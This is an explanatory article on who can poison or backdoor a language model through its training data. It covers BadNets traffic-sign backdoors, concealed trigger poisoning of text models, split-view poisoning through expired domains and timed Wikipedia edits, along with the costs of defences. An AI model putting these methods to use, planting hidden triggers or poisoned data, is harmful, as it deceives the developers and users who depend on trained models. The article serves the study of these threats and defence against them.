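# Who can compromise a language model through its pre-training: data contributors, upstream developers and downstream developers

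## How a language model is built and who can tamper with it

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Chatbots, coding assistants and software agents run on such models. Developers first pre-train the model to predict how text continues, using an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. In post-training, they turn this text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Other companies, laboratories or hobbyists often then take the finished model, adapt it and build products on it.

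Strangers write most of the text a language model is trained on, and other strangers may end up with the model. A data contributor is anyone whose text can end up in the pre-training corpus and who has no other access to the training. An upstream developer trains or modifies a model and passes it on to others. A downstream developer takes a model from someone else and adapts, deploys or studies it. Most people in these positions are honest, but each position gives a dishonest person a different way to do harm.

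### From a web page to a trained model

A post about bicycle brakes on a public forum can enter a model's training data after a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, fetches the page. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages, which supplied most of the pre-training corpus for the open model described in *Olmo 3* (2025). Web archives usually keep a page in two forms. As *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) explains, WARC records hold the raw server response with all its HTML, menus and banners. WET records hold the text that a simple program has extracted from that response, often with scraps of menu left in.

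Filtering comes next and removes most pages. Olmo 3's developers dropped documents whose web address contained a blacklisted word, about 1% of the pool. They deleted lines with too many digits and boilerplate such as "read more...", then discarded any document that had lost too much text. They also used a small classifier to keep only English text. The heuristic steps together removed 76% of the pool and the language filter another 2.5%, leaving a little over a fifth. Developers also commonly remove duplicates, so fifty copies of the brake post may count as one. Text extraction, filtering and the removal of duplicates make up the curation pipeline.

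These rules catch junk, but a fluent, plausible lie about brake cables passes them as easily as good advice does. A text's inclusion probability is the chance that it reaches the final corpus after being placed on the web. Olmo 3's one-fifth is only a rough guide to this probability, because the crawler may never visit the page, and an attacker can improve the odds by running publicly released filtering tools on a draft. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) assumes that the data contributor can do this.

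The surviving text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For a document of T tokens x₁, …, x_T, pre-training lowers the loss

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}), summed over t = 1, …, T,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token that the model had put at 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss; one that it had put at 0.01 adds 4.6. After each batch of text, the training program nudges the model's parameters, or weights (the billions of adjustable numbers inside it), in the direction that makes the loss smaller. The formula has no term for who wrote the document or whether it is true.

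In data poisoning, an adversary exploits this gap by placing text in the training data to change what the model does. The change can be general, such as a false belief about brakes, or it can be a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger may be a string, a topic or a situation. Backdoors are possible because the probability in the formula depends on all the earlier text. Training can make a continuation likely in one rare context while barely changing the model's predictions elsewhere, so the model appears normal in ordinary tests.

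### From a trained model to a product

Post-training uses far less data than pre-training. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, was trained on 22.4 terabytes of pre-training text, then on 5.14 terabytes of higher-quality text in a middle stage. Post-training began with 939,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers to instructions. It then used 378,000 examples for preference training, which pushes the model towards the better of two answers, and 29,900 for reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. If the pre-training text were all plain English, a person reading 200 words a minute without sleep would need about 40,000 years to read it, whereas a team could check a substantial sample of the post-training examples.

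*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) argues that anyone who can publish on the web can try to poison pre-training, whereas attacks on later stages assume access that an ordinary web user lacks. This distinction holds for a laboratory that writes its own post-training data, but less well for a small developer who downloads a free instruction dataset from a public repository. *PoisonForge* (2026) studies this second situation, with an adversary who can only add examples to an instruction-tuning dataset.

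The PoisonForge set-up also illustrates how researchers measure poison. In a typical configuration, the adversary inserts 10 poisoned pairs of instruction and response, so the poison count is 10. The pairs make up roughly 3,000 of 171,000 training tokens, a poison rate of 1.8%. The same ten texts would be a tiny share of a pre-training corpus, so it matters whether the count or the rate determines if an attack works. A later experiment with 250 documents examines this question.

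The attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the planted behaviour appears. It is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a success. For example, a backdoor meant to make the model recommend a certain shop scores higher if any mention of the shop counts than if only an outright recommendation does. Poison planted early must also persist, meaning that the behaviour is still there after later clean training. If a data contributor poisons pre-training, the behaviour has to survive more than a million post-training examples.

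Some developers release a trained model by selling access through an interface while keeping the weights on their own servers. Others publish open weights, parameters that anyone can download, inspect and retrain. A downstream developer may fine-tune such a model on company documents, connect it to tools and deploy it to customers. The data contributor comes first in this process, before the crawler collects the text. The upstream developer then trains the model and hands it over to the downstream developer, who usually has no record of what went into it.

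### What a threat model specifies

Security researchers describe an adversary with a threat model, a statement of what the adversary wants and can do. Without one, the claim that an attack works is uninformative, because nearly any attack works for someone who controls the whole training process. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. According to the OECD's summary, the goals are to violate a system's availability (whether it works at all), integrity (whether it does what it should) or privacy.

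For training attacks, the list needs two more items. One is the attacker's budget, because an attack with ten documents is different from one with ten million. The other is what the defender can see, because a backdoor that anyone could spot in the data is hardly a threat. Here is the full list for each of the three adversaries.

| | Data contributor | Upstream developer | Downstream developer |
|---|---|---|---|
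| **Goal** | Make future models repeat a claim or react to a trigger, or simply make them worse | Control a model that someone else has deployed, or get at that person's data | Recover private training text, or strip out safety training |
| **Access** | Public web pages | Data, training code and weights, until the handover | The finished weights; no influence on the original training |
| **Knowledge** | Public filtering tools, but not which pages the crawler will take | Everything about their own training; little about what the recipient will do next | Architecture and parameters; usually not the corpus |
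| **Budget** | A tiny share of the corpus | Up to a full training run, or a cheaper edit of an existing model | Computing power; no limit on queries |
| **What the defender can see** | The model's developer holds the poisoned text, among far too much other text to read | The recipient sees weights and behaviour, seldom the data | The original developer sees nothing after the download |

The entries describe typical cases, and some papers assume an adversary with less access or more. The propaganda study, for instance, assumes no access to training code, infrastructure, data or weights, so it treats influence over the corpus as a matter of chance.

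### Which risks are specific to large models

In *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Model*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) divided attackers at the pre-training stage into three groups similar to these: malicious contributors, developers and users. The malicious developers plant backdoors before releasing a model. The malicious users download a public model and try to extract its training data from the weights. They are "white-box" attackers, meaning that they know everything about the model except that data.

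The survey classifies only the risk from data contributors as specific to large language models. Developers of small models can look through their data, but a pre-training corpus is too big to audit, so toxic and private text inevitably gets in. Even in the training data of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, 0.2% of documents were toxic. The survey classifies backdoored releases and white-box data theft as risks common to all models. The history supports this, since researchers had planted backdoors in image classifiers years before.

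The kind of attack is "common to all", but its severity is less so. Wang and colleagues cite work in which larger models generally leaked more training data. They also review defences against backdoored models, such as pruning neurons that rarely activate on harmless text, and conclude that these are hard to apply to large language models because they require so much computation. Recipients of large models therefore have fewer defences against an old kind of attack.

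The survey also treats the data contributor as a fairly mild threat. In its account, contributors cause harm through toxic text and personal data, much of it posted without a model in mind, and only the developer plants triggers. Later work also considers contributors who plant triggers. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) lists four adversaries, including an external model poisoner, who may post forum content that makes a future model misbehave when a trigger phrase appears.

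The other three are a malicious developer, a malicious insider and an inference-time adversary, who only supplies inputs to a finished model. The insider, an employee with real access to data, code or weights, has no counterpart in the older survey's pre-training stage. Insiders are in a weaker position than a developer who controls everything, because they must still get past the organisation's code reviews and audits. Conversely, Zingg and colleagues have no separate entry for the downloader who attacks the weights. They treat that danger as a drawback of releasing weights openly, because anyone with the weights can cheaply fine-tune away the safety training and the developer can't take the model back.

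Zingg and colleagues are mainly concerned with what a recipient can check. Even when developers publish a model's weights, data and training pipeline together, an outsider has no practical way to confirm that the weights came from that data. Current large-scale training is not deterministic, so two runs with the same data and code produce different weights, and few organisations could afford the second run anyway. Methods for verifying training exist, but the one that Zingg and colleagues call effective has worked only for models of about a billion parameters. They base their assessment on a review of current tools and expect that better ones could change it.

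### Roles that shift and combine

The external poisoner described by Zingg and colleagues can also take a popular model, poison its weights and redistribute it under the original name. A careful recipient can detect this by comparing the file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) with the one the original developer published. By the definitions used here, the redistributor is a downstream developer of the original model and an upstream developer for everyone who downloads the copy.

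Honest developers are often both upstream and downstream. Locai Labs, a British company, post-trained its Jupiter-N-120B from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which puts it downstream of Nvidia and upstream of anyone who builds on Jupiter. Locai publishes all its post-training data, but the base model's pre-training data is only partly public, so someone who adopts Jupiter can't inspect everything it was trained on.

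Supply chains can also branch. *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the language model supply chain, describes downstream users who split, merge or convert models. A merged model has several upstream developers. The survey's risky "consumers" include people who inject malicious content while passing an artefact along, or who rework an existing one for malicious use. Zingg and colleagues note that developers often train on text generated by another model, and that the new model can inherit traits from that model. The other model's developer is then, in effect, a data contributor.

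Adversaries can also work together. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey), define collusion as explicit coordination in which adversaries use the outcome of one attack to improve a second. They distinguish eight roles in a machine-learning pipeline, from the data owner to the client who queries the finished model. Their threat model has seven parts: role, objective, capability, optimisation (whether the attack adapts to the model's answers), interaction with the model, knowledge of the model and knowledge of the data.

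Memorisation links poisoning attacks to privacy attacks. A model tends to respond differently to records from its training data than to other records, and a membership inference attack uses this difference to work out whether a given record was in the data. Someone who can add training data can choose additions that widen the difference, which makes the attack easier for a client who later queries the model. Duddu and colleagues found 28 papers on collusion between training-time and later attacks, and they explain this collusion through three factors that a poisoner can increase: how many unusual records the data contains, how differently the model treats data from inside and outside the training set, and how differently it treats subgroups.

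Poisoning doesn't help every later attack. Duddu and colleagues predicted that it would hinder model extraction, in which a client trains a copy of a model from its answers, and tested this on image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a copy built with 25,000 queries reached 56.09% accuracy when the original was clean and 34.80% at the lowest level of poisoning. But poisoning also reduced the original's accuracy from 62.24% to 33.69%, so part of the copy's lower accuracy may simply reflect the less accurate original. All five new experiments used images, and Duddu and colleagues call their method for predicting collusion a heuristic based on correlations. The method is useful for choosing which combinations of attacks to test on language models, but it is weak evidence of how strong the effect would be there.

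For language models, *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) studies a single adversary with both roles, who first poisons the training and later queries the deployed model to extract private records that other people contributed. In one version, the adversary can alter the loss function. According to the paper, this may be unrealistic outside federated learning, where many parties train a shared model together. In another version, the adversary contributes a small set of samples and never touches the training code or the weights, so the adversary could be a data contributor who later becomes an ordinary customer.

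Overlapping roles make blame hard to assign. Zingg and colleagues point out that if a recipient found a backdoor in an open model's published training data, this would not prove that the developer planted it, because another party could have poisoned the text before the developer collected it.

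## The earlier case: a backdoored traffic-sign classifier

A traffic-sign classifier takes a photograph and picks one label from a short list, such as "stop" or "speed limit". In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained classifiers that did about as well as a normally trained one on ordinary signs but labelled most stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs. The attacker in their paper is an upstream developer, and the victim is whoever adopts the network.

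### The dishonest trainer

Training a large image network took weeks of computation in 2017, so many users paid someone else to do it. In the main scenario of BadNets, the user sends a trainer the training images and specifies the number of layers in the network, their sizes and how they connect. The trainer sends back the weights. Because the user doesn't fully trust the trainer, they test the network on labelled images they kept back, and accept it if its accuracy reaches a target, a*.

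The trainer therefore needs weights that score at least a* on images the trainer has never seen, but answer differently from an honest network whenever the trigger is present. The user's check can't detect this difference, because none of the held-back images has the sticker.

The trainer may add images, change labels, adjust the training settings or even set weights by hand, but can't change the network architecture the user specified. The trainer therefore can't use the obvious design, which is to add a second small network that detects the sticker and overrides the first. Instead, the sticker detector has to be encoded in the weights of the original network.

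Gu and colleagues found that ordinary training on poisoned data is enough to put a backdoor in a network. They began with handwritten digits, where the trigger was one bright pixel in a corner that is normally dark. Across all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false label, the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the false label on at most 0.09% of the digits with the pixel.

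### A sticker on a stop sign

The traffic-sign experiment used 8,612 American road images in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The researchers copied images of stop signs, pasted a picture the size of a Post-it note onto the lower part of each sign, and changed the label to "speed limit". The picture was a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and they trained a separate network for each. The original stop signs stayed in the data with their correct labels, so the sticker distinguished the two groups, and a network could lower its loss by learning to detect it.

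| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean signs, average accuracy** | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| **Clean speed-limit signs, accuracy** | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| **Stop signs with the sticker that the network labelled "speed limit"** | not reported | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

The last row is the attack success rate. The averages on clean signs don't show all the damage. The bomb network lost 12 points of accuracy on speed-limit signs, which a user might have noticed by checking each class separately. According to the paper's introduction, the loss on clean images is under 1%, which matches the results for the yellow square and the flower but not the bomb.

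In another version, the yellow square made the network give any sign a random wrong label. Accuracy on signs with the square fell to 1.3%, compared with 82.0% for a network without the backdoor. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and their backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a physical sticker can work, but one photograph isn't enough to tell how reliably.

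### From American to Swedish signs

In the second scenario, a user downloads a trained network from a public repository, with no contract with whoever trained it. The user then adapts the network to a related task, a practice called transfer learning. Gu and colleagues acted as the attacker by training a backdoored network on American signs, then as the victim by adapting it to five classes of Swedish signs using only clean images. They kept the convolutional layers, which pick out shapes and colours, and retrained the last three layers from scratch.

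On clean Swedish signs, the adapted network was right 74.9% of the time, slightly more often than a network adapted from an original without a backdoor (72.7%). When the signs had the sticker, its accuracy dropped to 61.6%, while the other network's dropped to 70.2%. The sticker alone therefore has a small effect, and the backdoor accounts for most of the first network's drop.

The backdoor survived, but in a much weaker form. The adapted network still gave the right label to about three in five signs with the sticker, and the attacker could no longer choose the wrong label given to the rest. The backdoor survived because the victim never retrained the last convolutional layer. In the American network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in that layer that fired only when the sticker was present, and the same neurons fired in the Swedish network.

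The attacker can amplify these neurons before publishing the model. Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights leading into them by a factor k and repeated the adaptation. At k = 20, accuracy fell to 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on signs with the sticker. The latter is about 25 points below the accuracy of the network without a backdoor, which is the 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract. At k = 100, accuracy was 59.4% on clean signs and 30.8% on signs with the sticker, and a user would probably reject a network this inaccurate. They didn't test what happens when the victim retrains all the layers.

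Later work improved both defences and attacks. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) describes a defence that prunes neurons and then trains the remaining ones further. It cut the success rate of a traffic-sign backdoor from 99% to 29%, or from 90% to 37% when the attacker had prepared for the pruning. When the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer, the defence removed the backdoor completely in most cases. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) describes an attack that restores the attacker's ability to choose which wrong answer the model gives after transfer learning. The attacker ties the trigger to a class that the published model doesn't yet have, and the backdoor becomes active when the victim adds that class.

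Gu and colleagues looked at how a victim might download a backdoored model from the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular public list of 39 pre-trained networks. An attacker could edit the list to add a model or redirect an existing link. Twenty-two entries had no hash to check the download against. One model's hash didn't match its file, probably because the developer had updated the file but not the hash, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned the mismatch. Hashes don't protect against attackers who publish their own model, since they can publish the correct hash with it. Gu and colleagues recommended trusted sources and digital signatures.

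### Poisoning without control of the training

The trainer in BadNets controls everything except the architecture. Other researchers asked what an attacker could do by adding training examples alone. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked an older kind of classifier, which separates two classes with a boundary whose position depends mainly on the training examples nearest to it. Their attacker wants the classifier to make more mistakes in general, so there is no trigger. The attacker picks a point x_c with a false label and shifts it step by step to increase

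L(x_c) = Σ max(0, 1 − y_k f(x_k)), summed over a set of test examples,

where y_k is the true label of example k (+1 or −1) and f(x_k) is the score that the classifier gives it after training with x_c included. An example adds nothing to the sum if it lies on the correct side of the boundary with room to spare.

With 100 handwritten digits as training data, a single point of this kind raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20% in the runs that Biggio and colleagues show. The attacker needed to know a lot, including the learning algorithm and the training data. The attacker also had to set the label of the added point, which Biggio and colleagues call an important practical limitation. A spammer, for example, can send any message but can't make the recipient mark it as legitimate.

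Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, dropped the first of these requirements. Their attacker knows neither the model nor the rest of the data, but can add a few labelled images to the training set, for instance as an insider on the team that collects it. They attacked a face-recognition system trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people by adding five noisy copies of one person's photograph, labelled with someone else's name. In all ten repetitions, the system gave the wrong name to that photograph and to 20 new noisy copies of it.

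A backdoor that works for any face took more images. Chen and colleagues pasted a pair of glasses onto 57 faces and gave them all the same name. The system then gave that name to around 90% of faces wearing the glasses, and its accuracy on ordinary faces hardly changed. When they blended the glasses in so faintly that a person would hardly notice them, the success rate was still over 90% with 57 images with purple sunglasses, but 7.25% with 57 images with large black frames.

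The 57 poisoned images were about 0.01% of the dataset's 600,000, but this percentage understates how much poisoning the attack used. The dataset had about 470 images per person on average, so the poison would make up roughly a tenth of the pictures under the target's name. The training program also drew 90 images of every person in each pass over the data, so a rarely photographed person had the same weight as a famous one.

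### Hiding the trigger from a text search

A defender who suspects a particular trigger can search the training data for it. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, looked for poison that such a search would miss. They mainly attacked a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, trained on 67,439 examples, and used the title of a James Bond film as the trigger. They started with sentences that contained the title. An optimisation procedure then replaced words one at a time, estimating how training on each candidate would affect the model, until no part of the title was left.

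The attack's success rate was the share of 100 negative sentences about the film that the poisoned model called positive. With 50 poisoned examples that contained the film's title, the rate was 100%. With 50 that left the title out to hide the trigger, it was 49%. Accuracy on other reviews fell by at most 0.1 points. The victims' own users can set off this backdoor unknowingly by writing about the film, whereas the attacker on a face-recognition system has to appear in person wearing the glasses that trigger it.

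Finding the 50 hidden examples was laborious even in a dataset of this size. Wallace and colleagues ranked the training sentences from least to most probable under a language model, since the optimised sentences often read like gibberish. A person who checked the top 622 would have found 18 of the examples. Ranking by similarity to misclassified sentences about the film would have revealed 42, but the person would have had to read 1,555 sentences and know the trigger beforehand.

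They also tried the attack on a small language model that they were fine-tuning on about 50,000 Reddit comments, aiming to make it write negative text after the words "Apple iPhone". With 150 concealed examples, human judges found nearly 20% of the model's continuations negative. In machine translation, they tried to turn "iced coffee" into "hot coffee". The concealed examples in this test could contain "coffee", but not "iced" or "hot", and 150 of them worked in over 40% of the test sentences, counting only exact matches. The two rates aren't comparable, since they measure different kinds of success.

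### What the older threat model assumed

By the end of 2017, research had already described a malicious upstream developer, a backdoor that carries over to a downstream model, and attacks that need very few poisoned examples. The NIST taxonomy, as summarized by the OECD, introduces supply-chain attacks under generative AI, but BadNets had already described one against image classifiers. The scenario of a developer releasing a backdoored language model comes directly from this work.

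In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers took their terms from work on classifiers, where a "targeted" attack aims for one chosen wrong label and an "untargeted" attack aims for any wrong label. These terms don't always fit language models, because a model that writes whole paragraphs can go wrong in ways that neither term covers. Fendley and colleagues also found that some papers use "stealthy" to mean hard to detect, while others use it to mean small in quantity.

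These terms rest on assumptions that made sense for a traffic-sign classifier. Wallace and colleagues had already dropped some of them in their experiments on text generation, although they still added their examples directly to a fine-tuning dataset and never had to get them past a crawler and a filter. It is unclear whether each assumption holds for a model that learns from a large part of the web.

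| Assumption | How it appears in the older work | Question for a large language model |
|---|---|---|
| **Training examples have labels** | Gu and colleagues relabel stop signs; Chen and colleagues put the wrong name on a face | What can an attacker plant in plain text, where there is no label to falsify? |
| **The outputs form a fixed set** | Three kinds of American sign, or positive and negative reviews | What counts as a successful attack when the model can write anything? |
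| **The model has one task** | The furthest move in Gu and colleagues' tests is from American to Swedish signs | Does a behaviour planted in pre-training persist through post-training? |
| **Someone could inspect the data** | 8,612 road images; 67,439 training examples for film reviews | What can a developer still detect in a corpus that nobody can read? |
| **The share of poison is what matters** | Gu and colleagues report success with poison at 10% of the digit images; Biggio and colleagues plot error against the percentage of poison | If the clean data grows a thousandfold, does the attacker need a thousand times as much poison? |

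## Changing the web pages that a dataset points to

The researchers who attacked face recognition and film reviews put the poison into the training data themselves. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues asked how an outsider would get poison into a dataset. Their attacker has little money, knows nobody inside the organisation that compiles the dataset, and can't add or remove entries. The attacker can only change what a small number of web pages show.

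They found two situations in which this is enough. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and the content at an address can change before a developer downloads it. Other datasets use copies of Wikipedia made at predictable times, so a false edit only has to be online when the copy is made.

### Buying an expired domain

LAION-5B is a collection of five billion captioned images. The images would take up several hundred terabytes, so its maintainers publish a list of image addresses and captions instead. Anyone who wants to train on the collection runs a program that downloads the images from the original websites.

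Suppose one of these addresses belongs to a fruit shop and had a photograph of an apple when the maintainers made the list. The shop closes and lets its domain name expire, so anyone can register it. The new owner puts a different picture at the old address. A developer who downloads the dataset a year later gets the new picture with the old caption, although the list itself hasn't changed. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the downloader see different things at the same address. The attacker doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because they control the domain for as long as they pay for it.

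The paper covers ten datasets. Three (PubFig, FaceScrub and VGG Face) pair photographs of faces with names, and the other seven pair images with captions taken from web pages. None of the ten is a text corpus for training language models.

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in these datasets from two data centres, in May and August 2022, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains a registrar was offering for sale, leaving out those that squatters held. Finally, they ranked the domains by the number of images per dollar and worked out what share of each dataset $1,000 would buy. These are the results for six of the ten:

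| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PubFig** | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |
| **FaceScrub** | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| **CC-3M** | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| **LAION-400M** | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
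| **COYO-700M** | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| **LAION-2B-en** | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but a new dataset isn't safe either. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have controlled 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

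An attacker gains nothing if everyone already has a copy of the dataset. To find out whether people were still downloading, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, logged the requests to them, and answered each image request with a "not found" error. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains and at least half of its requests to the domains were for those images. By this strict count, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

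They also searched CC-3M and LAION-400M for signs that someone had already used the attack, looking for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. The only one they found was in CC-3M, and it belonged to a squatter who answered every image request with an advertisement.

### Working with captions the attacker can't change

Like the spammer in Biggio and colleagues' example, the new owner of a domain can't choose the label, because the caption is fixed in the published list. Carlini and colleagues worked around this by choosing domains whose captions already contained the word they wanted.

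To test this, the researchers trained a model that matches images with captions on LAION-400M, after replacing some of the images in their own copy of the dataset. For each of ten target words, they found 1,000 captions containing the word and paired them all with the same unrelated picture. If the word was "apple", the training data would repeatedly describe that picture as an apple. For 60% of the targets, the trained model gave the picture the false label.

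In a second test, they paired harmless pictures with captions that the dataset's metadata marked as unsafe. They wanted the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to block those pictures, and it blocked 90% of them. The domains for each test would have cost at most $1,000.

The attack replaced 1,000 images for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset. But Carlini and colleagues trained a single model with all the targets, so the dataset contained roughly 20,000 replaced images, or 0.005%. Each test had only about ten targets, so the success rates are rough. The experiment does show that an attacker doesn't need to control the labels, at least for a model that learns from captioned images.

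### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site, so developers who want its text download a dump, a complete copy that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes on a schedule. Moderators revert most vandalism within minutes, so such an edit made at a random time will seldom be in a dump. But if a false sentence is in an article when the article is copied, it stays in that dump even if a moderator deletes it from the website a minute later. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning poisoning" for deliberately timing edits so that they are copied before they are reverted.

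In 2022, the foundation began a dump of the English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs ran in parallel, and each worked through its own block of articles in numerical order. The whole run took nearly a day, so an attacker also had to know when a program would reach a particular article. This was predictable because the programs kept a steady pace from one dump to the next. If a program copied an article five hours into one run, it would reach the article about five hours into the next:

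t_i ≈ t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev),

where t_i is the time at which the program copies article i, t_0 is the start of the run, and "prev" marks the previous run. The foundation published the start times. Carlini and colleagues estimated the earlier copying times from the edits that had and hadn't made it into the previous dump, with an error of at most 27 minutes on average. Most of their predictions for the next dump were then right to within about 30 minutes.

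For ethical reasons, they made no edits themselves. To find out how long a bad edit lasts, they timed the reversions in 18 months of Wikipedia's public edit history. About 32% took more than an hour.

An attacker has to edit an article before it is copied into the dump, but late enough that moderators don't revert the change first. Carlini and colleagues calculated the chance of success for each article, using the less favourable value wherever a time was uncertain, and averaged the results. With the best timing, the average was 6.5%.

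The 6.5% figure is more useful as the odds that a false edit ends up in the dump than as the share of Wikipedia's documents that an attacker could poison, which is how Carlini and colleagues describe it. Someone who made one false edit to each of 100 articles could expect six or seven of the edits to end up in the dump. As they acknowledge, nobody could edit the whole encyclopedia this way, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans offenders. Their estimate also assumes the best timing, which they picked with hindsight, but it allows only one attempt per article, and a determined attacker could try again after each reversion.

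Many smaller Wikipedias were easier targets. Among 35 other languages, the rate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 had a higher rate than English. A small Wikipedia takes less time to copy and changes less between dumps, which makes the copying times easier to predict. Multilingual datasets also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia than English ones do.

### What the defences cost

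A maintainer can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image alongside its address. The download program computes the hash of each file it receives and discards the file if its hash doesn't match the published one. This works as long as the image was clean when the maintainer computed the hash.

Website owners routinely resize and recompress images for innocent reasons, and any change to the file changes the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in the original CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A developer who kept only the images with matching hashes would have lost two thirds of the dataset, mostly to harmless changes. Perceptual hashes tolerate small alterations and would keep more of the images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to pass that check.

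Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem. Six of the datasets now come with hashes of the image contents. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the download program responsible for about three quarters of the requests to their domains. But hashes help only if someone checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each verified them.

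Reviewers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy objected that the attack works only where standard protection is missing, so it reveals no new flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that the protection was missing from every large dataset of the previous decade. Three more datasets had appeared without hashes since they first released the paper, including RefinedWeb, compiled for the language model Falcon. The reviewers had a point about the technique, since criminals had long bought expired domains to exploit the trust attached to them. But the paper's main claim was about how people distribute datasets, and the later releases support it.

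The easier defence for Wikipedia is to copy the articles in random order. An attacker who doesn't know when an article will be copied has to keep the false edit online for the whole run. Carlini and colleagues estimate that moderators take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so a 24-hour run would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of articles. This assumes that the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit from new accounts.

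The foundation could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that moderators revert 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. The delay would hardly matter for pre-training, but someone would have to decide whose corrections to trust, and bad edits to articles that few people watch could still go uncorrected.

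Reviewing every edit before publication would be stricter but take much more work. In *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (2024), moderators who had dealt with such a system worried about the backlog of unreviewed edits. A delayed dump avoids most of this extra work because it uses corrections that moderators already make.

### How much of a language model's corpus is exposed

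Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model from Google, but its share of newer corpora is far smaller. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, while Common Crawl makes up 97%. Even if someone edited every Wikipedia article and 6.5% of the edits ended up in such a corpus, only about 0.004% of its documents would be poisoned.

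This seriously limits an attacker who needs a certain poison rate. It matters less if a fixed poison count is enough, or if the attacker only wants to change a model's output on an obscure subject that few other pages cover.

The 6.5% also covers only part of the inclusion probability, because an edit that reaches the dump still has to survive the curation pipeline. The propaganda study criticises Carlini and colleagues for not tracking whether their poison survived it.

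Buying expired domains is less useful against a corpus that developers distribute as finished text. A domain's new owner can't alter the copies already in Common Crawl's archive and has to wait for the crawler to return. But later crawls are harder to protect because, as Carlini and colleagues note, Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare a page with and no moderators to correct it. The propaganda study concentrates on these unmoderated pages, the larger part of the corpus, which an attacker can reach by posting comments on other people's websites.

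### The same weaknesses in 2025 and 2026

The hash check in img2dataset is still optional. According to its documentation, the program computes a hash of every image by default but compares it with a published hash only if the user asks. With the default settings, it therefore won't detect that an image has been replaced with a poisoned one.

Wikipedia's dumps have changed more. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) records that in January 2026 the foundation dropped the mid-month dump and began publishing a new kind of export alongside the old one. An attacker now has one scheduled dump a month to aim for instead of two. The foundation's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025) gives reliability as the aim, since engineers wanted to be able to guarantee a level of service. They kept the old system's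 file of current articles because many users depend on it.

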